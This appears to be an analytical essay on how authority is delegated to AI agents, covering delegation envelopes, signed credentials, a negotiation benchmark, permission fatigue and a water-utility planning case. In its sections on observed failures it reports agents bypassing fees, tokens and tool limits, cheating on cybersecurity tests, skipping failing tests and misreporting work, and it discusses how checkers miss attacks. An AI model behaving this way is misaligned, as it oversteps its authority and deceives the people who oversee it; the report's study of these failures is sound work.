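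## How are limited grants to AI agents written, and do the agents keep to them?

A contract lets the hospital group sue the supplier, but the AI system also needs limits that apply while it works. A human manager with $5,000 to spend on hay can usually guess what else her employer would object to. For AI agents, researchers are trying to write down more of these unstated limits, in a form that ordinary software can check before the agent places an order.

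### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the set of actions that an AI agent may take without approval its **delegation envelope**. An action is in the set only if it passes four tests:

- Semantic: it is what the user asked for.
- Evidentiary: it rests on information that the AI agent may use and that is recent enough.
- Procedural: it follows a permitted method.
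- Institutional: the AI agent's role gives it authority to act this way.

In symbols, the envelope is

*D* = {*a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)},

where *A* is the set of available actions, each Greek letter stands for passing one test, and ∧ means "and." Inside the envelope, the AI agent may act. At the boundary it must ask, and outside it must escalate to someone with more authority or abstain.

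In Armesto and Kolb's example, an employee needs a new flight because a meeting has moved. Suppose the AI agent finds one for $140 more than the original. The flight lands before the meeting and is in the same cabin (semantic). The agent used the current travel policy and a fare less than 15 minutes old (evidentiary). It checked the policy before searching and can release the seat if the plan falls through (procedural). The trip is domestic and the increase is below the company's $200 cap (institutional).

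The AI agent may therefore place a hold on the fare and draft a message about the change. It may not buy the ticket, because this grant lets it go no further than a hold. The agent would have to escalate if the flight cost $260 more or crossed a border.

The sample grant doesn't make clear when the AI agent should ask at the boundary. It lets the agent act on any increase up to $200, but Armesto and Kolb also want it to ask about an increase near the cap. The formula only treats an action as inside or outside the envelope, so whoever writes the grant would have to add a margin, such as asking about any increase over $180.

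A second definition deals with uncertainty. An AI agent may not be sure that it understood the request or that a fare is still available. An action is then authorized if

Pr[σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)] ≥ α(*R*(*a*)).

The left side is the probability that the action passes all four tests, given the terms of the grant and what has happened so far. *R* measures how severe the action is, and α is a threshold that stays the same or rises as severity increases.

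Suppose the AI agent is 99 percent sure that it understood the request, 95 percent sure of the fare, 98 percent sure of the procedure and certain about the cap. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all four tests are met is about 92 percent. Under a broader grant that also covers buying, a company might require 90 percent for a hold, which costs nothing to release, and 95 percent for a nonrefundable ticket. At 92 percent, the AI agent could hold the seat but not buy it. If it checked the fare again and became 99.5 percent sure, the combined figure would be about 96.5 percent, and the agent could buy the ticket.

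If the AI agent estimates those percentages itself, overconfidence widens its authority. Armesto and Kolb accept that such estimates can be wrong and that a system can game them.

They also show that permitted steps can add up to something forbidden. An employee may be allowed to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. The grant therefore needs conditions on whole sequences of steps, such as a limit on total spending or a rule about who approves what. In the hospital plan, thousands of small permitted changes could close a clinic that nobody had authorized the AI system to close.

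An envelope handles gaps differently from agency law, which lets an agent fill them with a reasonable reading of the principal's wishes. In the sample grant, the AI agent must ask if the meeting time is missing. A gap becomes visible this way only if somebody thought to include a field for it. The proposal is also untested. Armesto and Kolb, executives at a company that develops related tools, present it as a research agenda and report no new data.

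### Proving the grant to someone else

The farm that received the $9,000 hay order could not see the owner's $5,000 limit. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital credential that would let the farm check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has granted the permission the agent is using. A cryptographic signature ties the credential to the person's identity. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols that let someone give a calendar application access to an account, for example.

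South and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an AI agent to buy a flight. She could paste her card number into its instructions and tell it to stay within a budget, but the limit would depend on the agent's reliability and on nobody tricking it. South and colleagues would instead have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit.

The credential would solve much of the problem that apparent authority addresses, since a seller who receives a signed grant doesn't have to take the AI agent's word for what it is authorized to do. A seller who had read a $5,000 limit couldn't easily claim to believe that the AI agent could spend $9,000. But the signature proves only that the owner made the grant. The owner may not have wanted this hay, and the AI agent may be favoring the farm to benefit the agent's maker.

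A credential can also disclose what an AI agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a physician using a text-only AI agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with her ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent the whole patient record, including a video assessment that the agent can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If the credential had stated the limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

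A website might refuse even a valid credential. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated AI agent. Under their proposal, websites could restrict this access only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means. The AI agent would need no entitlement of its own, because it would exercise the user's. That fits agency law, but a shop can also refuse to deal with a human agent, so Pattison and colleagues need another reason to limit a website's choice. They point to the benefits for consumers, such as being able to compare prices across sites whose owners would prefer them not to shop around.

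### Narrowing a grant as it passes down

An AI agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, which may do the same with a third. Ibrahim and Li's *Overlaying Governance* (2026) requires each grant along the chain to be narrower than the one before, a property called **attenuation**. For example, the hospital's AI system, with access to all purchasing records, could let a second agent order bandages, and the second could let a third read bandage prices but order nothing.

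Ordinary access tokens handle delegation between AI agents badly because a server fixes their contents when it issues them, and a chain of agents needs many tokens nested inside each other. Ibrahim and Li treat delegation as a contract term that software evaluates each time an AI agent requests access. A grant might expire in ten seconds or apply only on secure hardware. An employee could let an AI agent read her email only while the agent is operating inside the company's network. The system checks both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited, and records the chain so the user can trace who acted under whose grant.

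Attenuation makes each delegated grant narrower than the original, but it doesn't limit total spending. An AI agent with a $5,000 limit might create ten others and give each a limit of $4,900. Together they could spend $49,000, so the system needs a shared budget. It also needs a rule on whether the first agent may delegate at all, as agency law has for subagents.

### Turning duties into tests

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests how well AI agents perform an agent's duties, using SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated negotiations over things like refunds, medical bills and used bicycles. The AI agent acts for a simulated principal, who sets two figures. The AI agent must never accept an offer below the lower figure, can accept one above the higher figure without asking, and must ask first about any offer in between. The principal also has secrets, such as a deadline, and documents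 that the AI agent may share only with permission.

The other side follows a script, so every AI agent faces the same opponent. Each of the 252 situations is played under seven tactics, including low opening offers, false urgency and hidden instructions to the AI agent. If the AI agent reveals its principal's limit, the opponent offers exactly that amount and stays there. In 30 percent of situations, the principal tightens the limit partway through.

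Liu tested 17 models whose weights anyone can download, using 1,435 of the 1,764 scenarios. An episode counted as a faithful success if it reached the right outcome without a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, had faithful successes in 75 percent of episodes, and the worst two in 6 percent each. A simple rule-based program reached 92 percent, though Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built.

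| Duty | What counts as a failure | Range across models | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Accepting a deal below the principal's limit | 1–26% | 1% |
| Obedience | Making a deal or sharing a document without required approval | 2–23% | 10% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing a sensitive fact | 3–33% | 7% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing a bargaining weakness | 0–13% | 0% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing the principal's limit | 2–80% | 2% |
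| Diligence | Not escalating when an institution stonewalls | 25–93% | 44% |

The last row covers only episodes in which an institution stonewalled. The benchmark also tests candor by counting episodes in which an AI agent asks its principal to approve an amount the other side hasn't offered. The rates ranged from 0 to 27 percent, and all but one model scored 7 percent or below.

Reaching a deal was poor evidence that an agent had represented its client well. Of the 13,755 agreements the models made, 48 percent involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. In one case, an internet company had offered a client a $140 credit. Her AI agent asked for $165 but added that she would complain to the authorities if she got less than $145. The company settled at $145, her limit. Since this was more than the first offer, she might never have learned that her agent had cost her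 up to $20.

Liu measured the effect of such remarks by adding to the rule-based program's messages one sentence that revealed the principal's limit. The program's average result fell from 0.70 to 0, on a scale where 0 is a deal at that limit and 1 is the best a faithful agent could get. This is close to a worst case, because the scripted opponent exploits a known limit more fully than current AI negotiators tend to.

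The benchmark defines loyalty more narrowly than the law does. Accepting too little money mostly resembles exceeding actual authority. None of the tests gives the AI agent's maker a secret interest in the deal, so a model could score perfectly on loyalty and still choose the $450 offer because its developer had an arrangement with the seller. The tested models had at most 120 billion parameters, and Liu turned off extended reasoning in those that allowed it, so the rates don't carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

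The results of trying to fix one model probably apply more widely. Adding a checklist of fiduciary duties to the instructions made no significant difference. Software designed to block unapproved deals stopped nearly all of them but did nothing about disclosure, because it didn't read the messages. Limits on purchases would have the same weakness, since an AI agent could stay within its spending limit and still tell the seller what the limit was.

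### Which failures do users notice?

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines failures that people met in practice. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding, and used a language model to find 4,367 that described an AI agent mishandling a task. They sorted the 6,623 separate failures in these posts into 23 categories and seven groups. Most of the groups resemble breaches of an agent's duties, though the matches in the last column below are approximate.

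| Group of failures | Share of reports | Closest duty |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting resources, running without progress or stopping early | 29.0% | Care |
| Ignoring instructions or an agreed plan | 26.8% | Obedience |
| Misreporting actions, tools or sources | 17.3% | Giving information |
| Misjudging the limits of its authority | 15.7% | Staying within authority |
| Flattery, overconfidence and similar conduct | 6.8% | Partly giving information |
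| Exposing information | 2.5% | Confidentiality |
| Passing a check while missing its purpose | 1.9% | Reading instructions in good faith |

In a case from the last group, a user asked an AI agent to make failing software tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. The group on authority includes complaints that agents asked too often, but complaints that they took consequential actions without asking were more than three times as common.

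The percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often AI agents fail. People tend to post about failures that annoy them, and they can't post about failures they never discover. To help address this, Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one that fit the definition. Each participant then read descriptions of five categories, and every category was familiar to at least one person. Fifteen of 17 people had encountered an AI agent that gave in to the user against the evidence, but only one of 14 had encountered one that exposed information.

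Users tended to expect that the categories they rated most serious, such as bypassing security controls, would also be the hardest to notice. This is a problem for a principal who relies on revoking authority after something goes wrong. It also makes the one-in-14 figure hard to interpret, because leaks may be rare or users may not notice them.

Some AI agents ask for permission as they work, which should catch problems earlier. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Nearly half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and about a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code,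 Anthropic's coding tool, approve 93 percent of its requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless.

Almost all respondents were more willing to let an AI agent read files than do other things. 62 percent would never give it sensitive data, and 56 percent would never give it full administrative control of a computer. More than three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These limits are roughly the software equivalent of reserved matters, but each person chose their own, and nobody checked whether they kept to them under a deadline.

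In a study by Yan that Salerno and colleagues discuss, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an AI agent's actions. Policies that the users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving approval to an automated reviewer. People chose "ask" for most items in their policies, and humans then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. A limited grant that requires an AI agent to ask at the boundary of its authority therefore depends on someone considering the question carefully.

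Technical permission can also be wider than authority. One interviewee gave an AI agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. The agent had permission to edit them, but under section 2.01 of the Restatement, a human in its place would have lacked actual authority to do so, since nothing suggested that the user wanted those edits. Software that checks only file permissions can't catch such edits, which is why Armesto and Kolb's semantic test checks whether the action fits the request.

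### What deployed models have done

Developers' own reports provide evidence about stronger models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of conduct by its model Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
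- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

The link-shortening case is the clearest example of disobedience because the limit was on the AI agent's own tool, while the fee and the token protected somebody else. A human agent who evaded them would wrong a third party and would probably exceed her authority too, since a principal who asks for information doesn't ordinarily ask her to get it without paying.

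The form is closer to an unauthorized statement in the principal's name, which she can't correct if she doesn't know her agent has made it.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the government agencies whose websites were involved. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company also cut live web access for internal evaluations. A list of incidents doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out how many tasks Claude completed without trouble.

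In some earlier incidents, which Anthropic considered much more serious, Claude had taken offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's September assessment found that the models had kept to solving the exercises, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never tried to hide the evidence. A human tester who honestly and reasonably thought a real server was part of the exercise might at least have a defense. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. Mistaken belief therefore can't be the whole explanation.

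Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar conduct in other companies' models. AISI counted a model as cheating if it left the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test or took a prohibited action. The Decoder reports that every leading model tested tried to cheat. AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules and made exceptions for itself. Clearer rules would not have helped much, because these models had understood the limits.

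Newer models sometimes keep to their limits much better. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

An AI agent that breaks no rules in one test may still break them occasionally elsewhere, and even a low rate adds up. If an agent broke a rule in 1 percent of tempting tasks, and the chance was the same each time, there would be about a 63 percent chance of at least one violation in 100 such tasks. Most real tasks are probably less tempting, but a large plan contains many tasks.

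A test of scope also misses AI agents that do too little. In one of the posts that Mittal and colleagues collected, an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, and the user later discovered that it had not updated one of them. A human agent who reported this way would breach her duty to give the principal accurate information, and perhaps her duty of care.

A delegation envelope would not catch the missing update, because leaving a file unchanged is not an unauthorized action. Somebody has to check the work itself, as this user eventually did.

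### Failing instead of finding a way around

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft for its own models, requires an AI agent that can't finish a task within its limits to fail the task rather than work around the rules. It also requires the agent to accept being shut down, and ranks human control above completing the work. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it in September 2026, so it is evidence of what the company wants from its models, not of how they behave.

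The rule fits the link-shortening case well, since Claude should have reported that it couldn't fetch the page. It is harder to apply when a refusal is ambiguous. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If a user forbids an AI agent to open a password file, the agent can reasonably look for a solution that needs no password, but it shouldn't get the password from somewhere else. Salerno and colleagues therefore want tools to let users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

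Failing a task also helps the principal only if the agent reports the failure. If a manager can't buy hay for $5,000 and tells the owner, he has time to raise the limit or call another farm, but if she says nothing, he may not find out until the horses have nothing to eat.

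## Should AI plans be approved by informed consent or by bounded delegation?

Limits on buying a flight or a load of hay are fairly easy to write, because each is a single purchase. Suppose instead a water utility serving 600,000 people asks an AI system how to replace its old pipes over the next ten years. The system returns a plan with 40,000 linked decisions about which pipes to replace and when, what to make the new ones from, and which valves to close in the meantime.

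An engineer who spent one minute on each decision would need about 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks, and would still miss how the decisions interact. Closing either the main under Mill Road or the one under Station Road in March might be harmless, but closing both at once could leave the hospital depending on a single old pipe. Most of the plan's roughly 800 million pairs of decisions don't matter, but the engineer has no quick way to tell which ones do.

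The utility's board could give informed consent to the plan, or it could use **bounded delegation**, which means giving the AI system discretion within stated limits and backing those limits with duties, reports and a power to stop the work.

### A disclosure and a grant

Informed consent wouldn't require the board to know every step, any more than a patient has to know everything her surgeon knows. The board would need the material facts, perhaps in a disclosure like this:

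> The plan replaces 310 miles of pipe and costs $500 million. It adds about $15 a month to household bills. We expect bursts to fall from 900 a year to 500. About 90,000 households will lose their water at least once, for up to eight hours. We would leave Eastside until the last three years, partly because a third of its pipe records are missing. Starting with Eastside would add $30 million. Repairing pipes only after they burst would be cheaper until year six and more expensive after that. Some combinations of closures may have effects that nobody has examined.

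A board member could read and understand all of this in a minute, but the AI system supplied most of the facts, and nobody at the utility can easily tell whether important ones are missing. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to this situation. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still give final approval.

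The last sentence of the disclosure is honest, but a board that agrees to it accepts risks that nobody has identified. That is close to delegating without the limits that a grant of authority would set.

For delegation, the board would adopt something like this:

- Budget: the system may commit up to $50 million a year, in contracts of no more than $2 million and twelve months each.
- Service: no household goes without water for more than eight hours at a time, or more than three times a year. Hospitals and people on home dialysis always have a supply.
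- Reserved matters: the board itself decides whether to do anything likely to change the quality of the water, to abandon a main for good, to buy from a company connected with the system's supplier, or to let another AI system do part of the work.
- Reports: every quarter the board receives figures for spending, bursts, outages and complaints in each district. The system reports any breach of a limit the same day.
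- Revocation: the board or its chief engineer can stop new work at any time, for any reason.

To adopt this, the board has to understand that the AI system may dig up any street in almost any order, and that the board may dislike the result, but it doesn't have to know which streets the system will choose. Hoffmann asked for much the same understanding from a donor.

### Asking at every step

The board might try to avoid both documents by approving each decision as it comes up. Over ten years that would mean about 16 approvals every working day, and people who approve things all day tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users now approve 97 percent of the coding tool's permission requests.

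Anthropic tested how carefully people read such requests. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. Using both would have stopped only 6 more commands than the checker alone, and 110 would still have got through.

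Anthropic published these figures to justify making the checker the default. The testers were also working on a practice project, so they had less to lose than a water utility's engineers. Low stakes don't explain why people did worse as they handled more requests, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that people pay attention when a system asks rarely and about something that matters. This gives some support to informed consent, but coding plans are usually short enough to read, so the finding may not extend to longer plans. Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the system will follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the system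 would do.

Consent to a plan also goes out of date. Suppose a hard frost in year two bursts 200 mains, and the AI system reschedules 3,000 decisions. The board consented to the old schedule, so it must either study the new one or pretend that its consent still applies. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, criticizes existing consent models for treating consent as a single event when AI agents work through many steps, retries and changes of course. Under the grant, the AI system can reschedule as long as it keeps to the limits, and the board can tighten those limits at its next meeting.

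### Without duties behind it

The law can accept a donor's limited understanding because her attorney owes her duties that a court can enforce. An AI system owes her no such duties, and current systems sometimes break limits that they have correctly identified.

Punishing the software would be difficult. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) says that an AI agent under sanction could clone itself and acquire new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company start another one to escape its debts. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that the law can't deter AI systems unless they can be told apart. It also says that holding people liable will often be insufficient, because a capable AI agent may do harm without asking or telling anyone. Blycha and colleagues quote the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering, which warns investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions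 bind the user or the business that deployed it.

The utility could buy some financial protection. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring AI agents to have registered capital or insurance, on the model of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed and that capped the owner's liability. A $20 million bond would pay for repairs to many flooded basements, but it wouldn't make the system loyal or adequately compensate residents for a month without safe water.

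A better reply is that informed consent also depends on enforceable duties. A patient can rely on her surgeon's account of the risks partly because a surgeon who lies could lose her license. If the board can't trust the AI system to choose pipes, it can't trust the system to summarize its own plan either. The lack of enforceable duties is therefore a strong reason to rely less on AI-written plans for essential services, or not at all, but it gives the board little reason to prefer consent to delegation.

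### Harm that breaks no limit

The grant caps spending and outages but doesn't set the order of neighborhoods. The AI system could stay within every limit and still leave Eastside until year ten because the records there are poor. A human planner who had worked for the board might realize that its members would hate this. The board could add a rule that no district's burst rate may exceed twice the average, but it would probably find another gap the next year.

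Informed consent does better on this point, because the disclosure mentioned Eastside. The board should therefore read a summary of the plan's main effects even if it chooses delegation. The summary would help it decide what limits to set, though the board would still depend on the AI system for the facts.

Reports could reveal the problem later, but a report can be as hard to judge as the plan. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers, to see which safeguards they clearly described:

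| Clearly described | Documents, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the AI agent uses its tools | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Where someone can stop it | 6 |
| Whether its checker is independent | 4 |
| How to undo or repair a mistake | 2 |
| How to challenge an action | 1 |

These counts cover only what developers and researchers publish, and a company may have safeguards it doesn't describe. Shi and DiFranzo also had one main coder, so another reader might have counted somewhat differently. They worry that a detailed record can be mistaken for accountability even when nobody has the power to intervene. They also warn that an AI system may write the evidence used to justify its own actions. For example, a quarterly report in which the AI system grades its own choice of pipes would be very weak evidence that it chose well.

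The board can partly avoid this by asking for facts that the utility can check without the AI system, such as bursts, invoices and hours without water. Its engineers could also pick 300 decisions at random and spend an hour on each, which would take less than half as long as spending a minute on each of the 40,000. If 1 percent of the decisions were bad, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if only four were disastrous, the sample would have about a 3 percent chance of including any of them. Records of bursts may also miss mistakes for decades, because a pipe that a contractor lays badly this year may not fail for thirty years.

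### Stopping too late

Once workers have filled an old main with concrete, the board gains nothing by revoking the grant that allowed it. In a smaller example from Jenkins and colleagues, an AI agent trying to book a table sends the user's address to a restaurant. The booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first still has the address. Jenkins and colleagues also warn that when a user withdraws consent, the withdrawal may not reach other AI agents further down the chain, which then carry on as before. In the water utility's case, the twelve-month limit on contracts would contain some of this damage.

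A power to revoke is therefore most useful before irreversible steps. Shi and DiFranzo would place a checkpoint there, and would require more evidence and more independent review the harder an action is to repair. They point out that approval after a payment or deletion comes too late.

Revocation can also fail because nobody remembers how to do the work. Mitchell and her coauthors argue that overseeing AI systems wears down the skills that oversight needs. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. In six years, the utility's best planners may have retired, and the others will have spent that time reading proposals. A reader of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay about putting AI systems in charge of major decisions, similarly commented that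 reviewing somebody else's options doesn't exercise the ability to come up with them.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, requires that people be able to take back any delegated task "without friction or stigma," on the grounds that organizations under pressure to produce keep delegating more. The utility could have its engineers plan one district by hand every year. That would cost money and look most wasteful when the AI system was doing well, so the utility might soon cut it from the budget.

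### People who never agreed

The owner of a café on Mill Road will lose most of her customers while the street is closed. She didn't adopt the grant or read the disclosure.

A principal can authorize an agent to deal only with the principal's own rights. The son who sold his mother's house could end her lodger's stay only as far as she could have ended it herself. Similarly, the board can let an AI system dig only where the utility has a legal right to dig. Shi and DiFranzo argue more generally that a user's consent doesn't settle whether an action that changes another person's life is legitimate.

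Informed consent has no advantage here, because the board would be giving it, not the café owner. If the utility needed her consent, it would also need the consent of everyone else on its pipes, and one refusal could leave a whole street with bad water. Individual consent works fairly well in medicine because an operation mostly affects the patient. A water utility may burden people over their objections because a legislature has given it that power, usually along with elections or a regulator, public hearings and sometimes compensation. Approving an AI plan by either method shouldn't enlarge that power.

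It could, however, weaken the protections that go with the power. If the café owner complains that December is her best month, a clerk who can only tell her that the system chose December cannot help her. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) find that computer science has given too little thought to outsiders who deal with AI agents. Shi and DiFranzo found that 30 of their 63 documents clearly described effects on other people but rarely offered those people notice or a way to object. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each important action an identifier, so that someone who never used the AI agent can find out who is responsible and ask for a correction. The café owner would need notice before the closure, a reference number and a person with the authority to move the date.

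Another approach is to treat every effect on other people as a reserved matter. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who lets Claude Code work without step-by-step approval on all the code he writes. When it reviews other people's code for him, he checks each comment or action himself. This rule is sensible for Kai because his own code is a large part of his work. But nearly everything a water utility does affects somebody, so the same rule would send most of the 40,000 decisions back to the board. The board would have to choose which decisions to reserve based on how severe their effects could be. An eight-hour outage might require only a notice, while a closure that could ruin a business might need a human decision after the owner has had a chance to speak.

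### Discretion for most choices, consent for a few

Agency law uses both models. The menagerie's manager could buy tapirs at her discretion, but she needed the owner's informed consent to sell him her own giraffe. The utility could divide its plan the same way. If 40 of the 40,000 decisions were reserved matters and the board spent four hours on each, it would spend 160 hours, or 16 a year, on questions it has a chance of understanding. If the system's supplier owned part of a pipe-lining company, for example, the board would need to see the size of the stake, two rival quotes and the cost of not lining the pipes.

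In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind recommend something similar. They would let an AI agent proceed with unimportant or predictable tasks, and would demand more thought from people as uncertainty rises. Agents would need explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. Where one agent passes work to another, they suggest "liability firebreaks," points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that follows or stop and get new authority from a human.

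Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, tries to calculate when to ask again. The setting is a hospital where a patient has agreed to let a robot nurse help with "daily care," and the nurse passes a task to other robots. Each proposed action gets a score from 0 to 1:

Γ is a weighted sum in which irreversibility has a weight of 0.4, and time since consent, length of the chain, and vagueness of the consent each have a weight of 0.2.

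Each of the four quantities also runs from 0 to 1. Giving the patient a pill three hours after she agreed scores 0.6 for irreversibility, 0.375 for time, 0.6 for the chain and 0.3 for vagueness. The combined score is 0.495, which is above the chosen threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask her. Moving her pillow has a combined score of 0.215, so the robot may go ahead.

The weights are only illustrative, and the formula has some odd results. If the robot brought the same pill immediately, the score would drop to 0.42 and the robot wouldn't ask, although the patient had still never mentioned medicine. Haklidir adds a separate check for whether the patient authorized that type of action, and a fixed rule that the most irreversible actions always need fresh consent. The fixed rule is probably more useful to the utility than the score, because filling in a main would need the board's fresh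 consent however recent or clear its earlier instructions were.

### Who notices that a choice is reserved?

The board has reserved for itself any decision likely to change water quality. In year three, the AI system closes a small valve on Elm Street for a routine repair. The closure reverses the flow in a hundred-year-old main and stirs up sediment, and brown water comes out of taps a mile away. Only the system's model of the network could have predicted this. If the system doesn't flag the closure, the board won't know that it had a decision to make.

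Agency law has the same gap, since the menagerie's owner relied on his manager to tell him about the giraffe. But the manager knew that the giraffe was hers, while the AI system might not classify sediment as a water quality issue. Unlike the AI system, she also had something to lose by keeping quiet.

The board could define reserved matters by features that people can see, such as any pipe wider than 24 inches or any valve within a block of a hospital. It would then have to consider some harmless closures and would still miss Elm Street. Engineers could also slip in a few closures that they know would stir up sediment and see whether the system flags them, though a capable system might recognize the test.

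A second AI system could look for reserved matters that the first one missed, but if the utility's maps give the wrong age for the main, both systems will be wrong about it. Checkers also miss things for other reasons. When Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated checker with synthetic examples, the checker missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed those examples to get through, so the figures don't predict performance on ordinary work. But at a 7 percent miss rate, a checker would miss about three of the board's 40 reserved choices.

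None of these methods closes the gap. If only the AI system can recognize a certain kind of choice, the board has in practice delegated that choice, even if the document lists it as reserved. The board would do better to admit this when it writes the grant, and to decide whether it still wants to make the grant.

### When the AI system outgrows its principal

The gap will widen as AI systems become more capable, because they will face more choices that nobody thought to reserve. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a **trust handoff**, people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on them not to. In a **decision handoff**, AI systems make the decisions, in practice if not on paper. Kokotajlo compares this to a kingdom where a child king holds the legal authority, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to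 war should study his grand vizier.

In its grant, the water board openly delegates most decisions about pipes to the AI system, but it places much less trust in the system as long as people or ordinary software control the valves, the bank account and the records. If the same system also runs the pumps and writes the reports, the board is trusting it far more, perhaps without noticing.

Although informed consent appears to hand over neither, a board that approves every plan it can't understand is in the child king's position. It may also have fewer limits in place because it believes it is deciding. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested the term "epistemic handoff" for the case of a president who makes all his own decisions from briefings that an AI system wrote.

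Trustworthiness doesn't settle who should decide. Kokotajlo imagines a nonprofit's board considering a chief executive who would never lie to it or resist dismissal, but who likes risk much more than the board does. An AI system could likewise be perfectly honest and still care less than the board about how long Eastside waits. The board would struggle to keep that decision for itself, because the wait depends on thousands of small scheduling decisions.

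Another reader objected that "trust handoff" is a vague term. A company's employees could wreck the company if they all decided to, yet nobody would say that the shareholders had handed over trust. This reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is, and whether people depend on one AI system or on several competing ones. Those questions are more practical for someone writing a grant of authority, because the grant can change the answers.

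Kokotajlo expects powerful organizations to trust AI systems too early but hand over decisions to them too late. They would give the systems enough power to be dangerous while keeping a human in the loop who mostly slows things down. A water utility could make both mistakes by letting an AI system control the pumps but making urgent repairs wait for a monthly meeting.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers the extreme case in which people leave nearly all the work of managing AI risks to AI systems because people can no longer check that work. For this to go well, the systems must not be secretly working against people, and they must be wise and well-intentioned even on tasks nobody can grade. People would still make the decisions about long-run values. Redwood Research also describes partial deferral, in which people defer on some tasks and keep control of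 others. It prefers systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, since stronger ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. On that advice, the utility should choose the weakest system that plans pipes well.

Bounded delegation is the better model for the utility as long as the bounds hold whether or not the AI system cooperates. A bank can refuse a payment above $2 million without knowing what the system intends. Once a system could get around the bank, the engineers and the reports, the limits would hold only while it chose to respect them. The board would then need the kind of evidence about the system's character that Redwood Research describes, which informed consent to its plans would not provide.

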